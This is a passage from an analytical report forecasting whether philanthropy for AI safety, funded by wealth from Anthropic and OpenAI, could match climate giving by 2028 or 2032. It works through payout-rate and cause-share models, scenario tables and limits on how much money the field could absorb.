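| Flat at the 2024 level | 6 | 11.7–18.4 | 15 |
| Doubled again | 12 | 23.4–36.8 | 30 |

The flat line would be a cut after inflation. It is possible, especially if share prices fall or American donors become more afraid of the government, but ClimateWorks' early reading for 2025 makes it look a little pessimistic.

The doubled line continues the recent trend. If foundation giving grew by 27% a year again and individual giving by 10%, the total would be about $29 billion in 2028. But repeating a growth rate gets harder as the total rises. Annual climate giving rose by between $5.7 billion and $8.4 billion from 2020 to 2024, and it would have to rise by $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to double again. New donors also accounted for a lot of the earlier growth. The Bezos Earth Fund's $519 million in 2021 was equal to more than 40% of ClimateWorks' first estimate of that year's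 increase in foundation giving.

Growth of 9% a year, about half the earlier rate, seems more likely than either line. At that rate, climate donors would give $16.5 billion to $26 billion in 2028.

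## Under what conditions would AI safety match climate giving, and when?

To match climate giving of $16.5 billion to $26 billion in 2028, AI safety donors would have to give 9 to 14 times what they expect to give in 2026. The new AI wealth is large enough to cover that, since Anthropic's three charitable blocks and the OpenAI Foundation's stake were worth about $650 billion at 4 December prices. But the people who control this money would have to pay it out much faster than rich donors usually do, and give AI safety a larger share than seems likely. AI safety groups would also need many more staff to spend it.

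### How much could AI donors give to all causes?

The best-known estimate is about $370 billion. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, reached it in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by adding up three pools of money. The table compares her figures with the values on 4 December.

| Pool | How Ransohoff calculated it in May | Her value, $ billion | 4 December, $ billion |
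|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | 220 | 275 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | 90 | 170 |
| Anthropic's employees and the match | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because Anthropic's value had grown | 60 | 99 |
| Public Benefit Fund | Did not exist yet | none | 107 |
| Total | | 370 | 651 |

She then assumed that donors would want to spend about 10% of the money each year, which gives $37 billion. She called 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. If the companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, the total would be around $100 billion a year. At the December values, 10% would be $65 billion.

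Ransohoff's figures cover all causes and describe what donors might intend to spend. She warned that actual spending could be much lower if donors couldn't find enough projects they liked, or if the companies did poorly. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving later gave a similar figure of $40 billion a year, but TNW points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's model restated, so it isn't independent evidence.

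In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion in July, Berger called her inputs reasonable as rough orders of magnitude and said a 10% payout was "not a crazy assumption". But he said the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure of $40 billion suggests, because the outcome depends on the value of two volatile companies and on how quickly an unprecedented wave of giving begins.

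The other speaker, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rich people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, but donors who expect AI to end material scarcity within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to spend their money before then.

AI safety funding could not match climate giving at Reich's lower payout rate of 1.5% a year. The four pools would then give $9.8 billion a year to all causes combined. Even if all of it went to AI safety, on top of what present donors give, the total would fall just short of ClimateWorks' lowest estimate of climate giving in 2024.

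The two rates aren't quite comparable, though, because Reich's is a percentage of everything rich people own, and Ransohoff's is a percentage of money already set aside for charity. The OpenAI Foundation can't keep its wealth for private use. It can still give slowly, but Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year. Reich's rate is a better guide to what Anthropic's founders might do, since they still own the shares they have pledged.

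Some people who work in philanthropy expect less than either speaker. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement about AI money with earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and predicts that the money won't be as transformative as people think. The comparison is a fair warning that the money may arrive more slowly than expected, but it is weaker evidence that the total will fall short, because one of the new pools already belongs to a charity and Anthropic has promised to multiply its employees' gifts.

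### A model of what AI safety could receive and use

Chuzeville tried to narrow Ransohoff's estimate down to strict AI safety. His model, published in July, works like a funnel:

1. It starts with the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($221.5 billion) and the Anthropic founders' pledge ($78.3 billion).
2. It removes money that the owners can't yet turn into cash.
3. It estimates how much of the rest goes into charitable vehicles, and how much those pay out each year.
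4. It takes the part of that payout that goes to strict AI safety, which gives a yearly funding target.
5. It compares the target with what the field could use well, given how many skilled people it has.

In the base case, AI safety funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, because both pools become much easier to sell that year. Funding then stays almost level until 2035. But the field can use only $0.92 billion of that in 2028. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can first spend the full $6.84 billion in 2033.

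The listing has so far supported the model's timing. The Anthropic founders' lock-up ends by November 2027, and OpenAI hopes to list that year, so 2028 could well be the first full year when holders in both pools can sell freely. They seem much less likely to reach their normal rate of giving that same year. Bezos' climate fund, for example, is still far behind schedule six years after he announced it.

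The model's assumptions about how much of the money reaches AI safety are also very optimistic. The founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly target, or $4.70 for every $100 in their pool. If they paid out 10% a year, 47% of their grants would have to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion, or $1.43 for every $100 in its pool. At a 5% payout, 29% of its grants would have to go to AI safety. Both shares exceed the highest estimates in the earlier table, 40% for the founders and 25% for the foundation.

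Applying the model's rates to the December values would give about $12 billion a year for AI safety. That would slightly exceed ClimateWorks' lowest estimate for 2024, even without money from Anthropic's employees or its Public Benefit Fund. The increase comes entirely from higher valuations; the founders owned about 9% of Anthropic at the listing, less than the roughly 11% the model seems to assume.

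The spending limit looks too low at first, because AI safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, twice the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028. Either the field will soon waste a lot of money, or the limit covers a narrower set of spending than the funders' figure.

Much of the difference comes from scope. Manifund's total for 2025 is 2.6 times the model's baseline for that year. Multiplying the model's 2028 limit of $0.92 billion by 2.6 gives about $2.4 billion, which is well above the plans for 2026. The scaled limit is therefore plausible for a wider definition of the field, but the original $0.92 billion is not directly comparable with Manifund's totals or ClimateWorks' figures.

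### What cause share would match climate giving?

The funnel can be reduced to one formula:

> **Yearly AI safety giving = present giving + (assets × payout rate × cause share), added up for each pool**

The field's capacity to absorb money then limits how much of this it can spend well. Present giving is $1.6 billion a year, Manifund's expected total for 2026 minus the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. The foundation has its own row in the table, so including its grants here would count them twice.

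Here is the formula with December values, a payout rate of 5% for every pool and the middle estimates of strict cause share.

| Pool | Assets, $ billion | Payout rate | Cause share | For AI safety, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees and the match | 99 | 5% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's founders | 170 | 5% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 107 | 5% | 5% | 0.3 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 275 | 5% | 6% | 0.8 |
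| Present giving | | | | 1.6 |
| Total | | | | 5.2 |

Employees and founders account for 41% of the assets but 70% of the new money. The OpenAI Foundation has the most assets, but it supplies less than a quarter of the new money because few of its grants seem likely to go to strict AI safety.

The average cause share across the four pools is 11%. The next table uses the formula to show what that average would have to be for AI safety to match climate giving. The targets for 2028 and 2032 assume that climate giving grows by 9% a year.

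| Target | Amount, $ billion | Cause share needed at a 5% payout | Cause share needed at a 10% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate foundations, 2024 | 6 | 14% | 7% |
| Climate foundations, 2028 | 8.5 | 21% | 11% |
| Climate foundations, 2032 | 12 | 32% | 16% |
| All climate giving, 2024 | 11.7–18.4 | 31–52% | 16–26% |
| All climate giving, 2028 | 16.5–26 | 46–75% | 23–37% |
| All climate giving, 2032 | 23–37 | 67–108% | 33–54% |

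AI safety funding could plausibly match giving by climate foundations. If the pools of AI-derived wealth paid out 10% a year, the middle estimate of 11% of the payout going to AI safety would be just enough in 2028. Matching all climate giving that year would take two to three times that share, or about half of the payout or more if the pools paid out only 5%. By 2032, a 5% payout would fall short of the top of the range for climate giving even if all of it went to AI safety.

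The share needed to match climate giving was higher before the latest rise in Anthropic's stock. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $81.91 on 24 November. At that price the four pools held about $520 billion, and a 10% payout would have matched all climate giving in 2024 if 19% to 32% of it had gone to AI safety. Ten days later the required share was 16% to 26%, although no donor had changed any plans.

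The formula leaves out the other AI fortunes, which would probably add only about $0.2 billion a year. That estimate could be too low if Good Ventures really owns 0.8% of Anthropic. Paying out 10% of that stake each year, with half the payout going to AI safety, would add about $0.8 billion a year.

It also assumes that current donors will keep giving the same amount, but they may not. If new donors fill the best funding gaps in AI safety, Coefficient Giving could reasonably move some of its money to global health or farm animal welfare. New giving would then partly replace old giving.

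### Scenarios for 2028 and 2032

The low, middle and high scenarios use different share prices, payout rates and cause shares. For 2032, the payout rate is 1% in the low scenario (close to what rich Americans usually give), 5% in the middle scenario (the legal minimum for private foundations) and 10% in the high scenario (Ransohoff's assumption). The 2028 rates are half of these because most of the founders' shares will have been sellable for only a few months when the year begins.

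| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices compared with December 2026 | Half | The same | Double |
| Value of the four pools, $ billion | 325 | 650 | 1,300 |
| Payout rate in 2028 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Payout rate in 2032 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Average strict cause share | 4% | 11% | 32% |
| **AI safety giving in 2028, $ billion** | **1.7** | **3.4** | **22** |
| **AI safety giving in 2032, $ billion** | **1.7** | **5.2** | **43** |
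| Amount the field could spend in 2028, $ billion | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Amount the field could spend in 2032, $ billion | 1.7 | 5.2 | 11 |

(The pools keep the same value from 2028 to 2032, as if investment growth replaced whatever they paid out. The high scenario includes no extra shares for the Public Benefit Fund.)

In the middle scenario, AI safety giving nearly triples by 2032. Climate giving would still be 4.5 to 7 times as large, down a little from 6 to 10 times on this year's plans, but the gap in dollars would widen from about $10–16.5 billion a year to $18–31 billion.

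In the low scenario, almost nothing changes. Climate donors would give 13 to 21 times as much as AI safety donors in 2032. Very little of Anthropic's and OpenAI's wealth would have reached AI safety by then, though the rest could still be given later.

AI safety giving matches climate giving only in the high scenario, where it falls within the climate range in 2028 and passes the top of it by 2032. That scenario requires share prices to double, donors to pay out quickly, and AI safety's share of giving to be three times the middle estimate. These conditions are partly linked, because rapid AI progress could raise share prices and also make donors more worried and more willing to give quickly, but the combination still seems unlikely. Berger expects donors to defer to existing organisations such as Coefficient for "well under 50 percent" of the money. If half of the money did follow Coefficient's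 example, and half of that went to AI safety, the field would get 25%. Other donors would have to give enough to AI safety on their own to bring the overall share up to 32%.

The spending limits in the middle and high scenarios assume that the field's workforce keeps growing by 40% a year and that the field can spend $1 million a year per person. At $500,000 per person, the limits would be half as high. At $1 million, the same method gives $1.4 billion for mid-2026, close to the $1.5 billion that the main funders would pay out this year if Coefficient spread its grants over two years. That suggests $1 million per person is about right for now, though it doesn't show that the field can keep growing so fast.

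Some of the new money could arrive before 2028. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold the existing shares offered in the listing, so they already have just under $2 billion in cash, before tax. If they donated all of it in 2027, with 15% going to AI safety, the field would get about $0.3 billion, which is less than Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone.

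### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts with the middle scenario for 2032 and changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares each result with the midpoint of climate giving, which is $30 billion if that giving grows by 9% a year.

| Assumption changed | Range | AI safety giving, $ billion | Climate dollars per AI safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.2 | 5.8 |
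| Share prices | Half to double | 3.4–8.8 | 8.8–3.4 |
| Payout rate | 1% to 10% | 2.3–8.8 | 12.9–3.4 |
| Cause share | 4% to 32% | 2.9–12.0 | 10.2–2.5 |
| Climate growth | 19% a year to none | 5.2 | 11.6–2.9 |

The cause share could do the most to close the gap. Raising it from the middle to the high estimate would more than double AI safety giving, to $12 billion. It is also the hardest assumption to check. UA.News reports that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest the Anthropic money will go largely to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research. That supports a fairly high share for employees, but it is much weaker evidence of how the founders and the OpenAI Foundation will give, and they together control more than two thirds of the assets.

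A slow payout could be the main reason the gap stays open. At 1% a year, the new pools would together add only $0.7 billion. Even donors who care about AI safety could have little effect on the field for decades.

No single change in the table would bring AI safety giving up to the level of climate giving. A high cause share combined with a 10% payout would raise it to $22 billion, almost the bottom of the climate range for 2032. It would pass that point only if share prices also rose or climate giving grew more slowly.

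Payout rates will probably differ between pools, and the people most likely to fund AI safety may also give fastest. If Anthropic's employees used donor-advised funds that paid out 9% a year, the median rate, AI safety giving would rise by about $1 billion. At the average rate of 25%, it would rise by about $5 billion, nearly doubling the middle scenario's total. But at that rate the pool would shrink quickly unless its investments grew, so employees could give very large amounts for a few years around 2028 and much less by 2032.

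Share prices matter less than the attention they get might suggest. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* lists analysts' targets for Anthropic's shares from $105 to $150. In the middle scenario, AI safety giving differs by about $1 billion a year between the two ends of that range. A halving or doubling of the share price would matter more, and either could easily happen. According to an analysis MarketBeat cites, Anthropic needs revenue of about $1 trillion within a decade to justify its price, roughly 15 times its latest annualized quarterly revenue.

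AI safety giving depends much more on Anthropic's share price than on OpenAI's. In the middle scenario, a 50% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce giving by about $1.4 billion a year, compared with only $0.4 billion for the same fall in OpenAI's. This is fortunate for AI safety groups, because OpenAI currently looks the weaker of the two. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter. Anthropic's shares dropped overnight on the news but closed at a new high the next day.

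Growth in climate giving affects whether and when AI safety giving matches it about as much as the payout rate does, but AI safety donors have no control over that growth. If climate giving stayed at its 2024 level until 2032, it would still be almost three times the middle estimate for AI safety. If it doubled every four years, it would reach $60 billion by 2032, and only the high scenario for AI safety would come close.

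### What if AI safety is defined more broadly?

The average cause share in the middle scenario rises from 11% to 24% if we count all of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme and use the broad estimates for the other donors. AI safety giving in 2032 then rises from $5.2 billion to $9.4 billion, so climate donors give about three times as much as AI safety donors instead of six times.

More than 60% of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation. If it paid out 5% a year and gave a quarter of that to AI resilience, the programme would spend $3.4 billion annually, but it has announced a little over $130 million so far. The broad definition therefore makes the forecast depend more on an organisation that has barely begun to give in this field.

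At a 10% payout, broad AI safety giving would be $17.3 billion a year. If the pools reached that rate by 2028, the total would just pass the bottom of the climate range. This is probably the least demanding route to a match, because it requires neither higher share prices nor unusually keen donors.

But anyone who widens one side of the comparison should also widen the other. Protecting people from engineered pandemics is more like climate adaptation than like cutting emissions, and adaptation would add at least $1.3 billion to climate giving in 2028 if it kept growing by 10% a year. The bottom of the climate range would then be $17.8 billion, again slightly out of reach for AI safety giving.

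### When could AI safety spend as much as climate donors give?

AI safety could appear to overtake climate long before it spent as much. Suppose Anthropic's founders gave a new AI safety foundation $20 billion in 2028, just 12% of what they have pledged, to spend over ten years. A count of commitments would include the full $20 billion in one year, enough to lift AI safety into the climate range even in the middle scenario, but under ClimateWorks' rule the gift would add $2 billion a year.

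Counting commitments would also make climate giving look larger. Jeff Bezos' 2020 pledge alone exceeded the midpoint of ClimateWorks' estimate of climate giving for that year. Comparing pledges to AI safety with money climate groups received would therefore understate climate giving relative to AI safety.

If only spending counts, the number of people in AI safety matters more than the amount of money available. The table shows the first year the field would be large enough to match climate giving if its workforce kept growing by 40% a year and climate giving grew by 9%.

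| Climate total to match | At $1 million per person | At $500,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations only | 2033 | 2036 |
| Foundations and individuals, midpoint | 2037 | 2039 |

In Chuzeville's model, the field's capacity grows slightly faster, by about 49% a year after 2028. Adjusting the model to Manifund's wider scope, as before, would move the 2037 date only a year earlier, to 2036.

These dates are the earliest the field's size would allow, and they could easily be too optimistic. Matching climate giving in 2037 would take about 46,000 people, each spending $1 million a year. The field had 1,100 people in 2025, and few fields have kept up 40% annual growth for more than a decade. AI agents could shorten the wait if they let each researcher make good use of several million dollars of computing. At $3 million per person, a field of 15,000 people could spend $45 billion a year, and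 the same growth rate would bring it to that size by 2033.

Donors would also have to give enough of the money to AI safety. At December share prices, giving $46 billion in 2037 would require about $7 of every $100 in the four pools each year. In the middle scenario, the figure is 55 cents.
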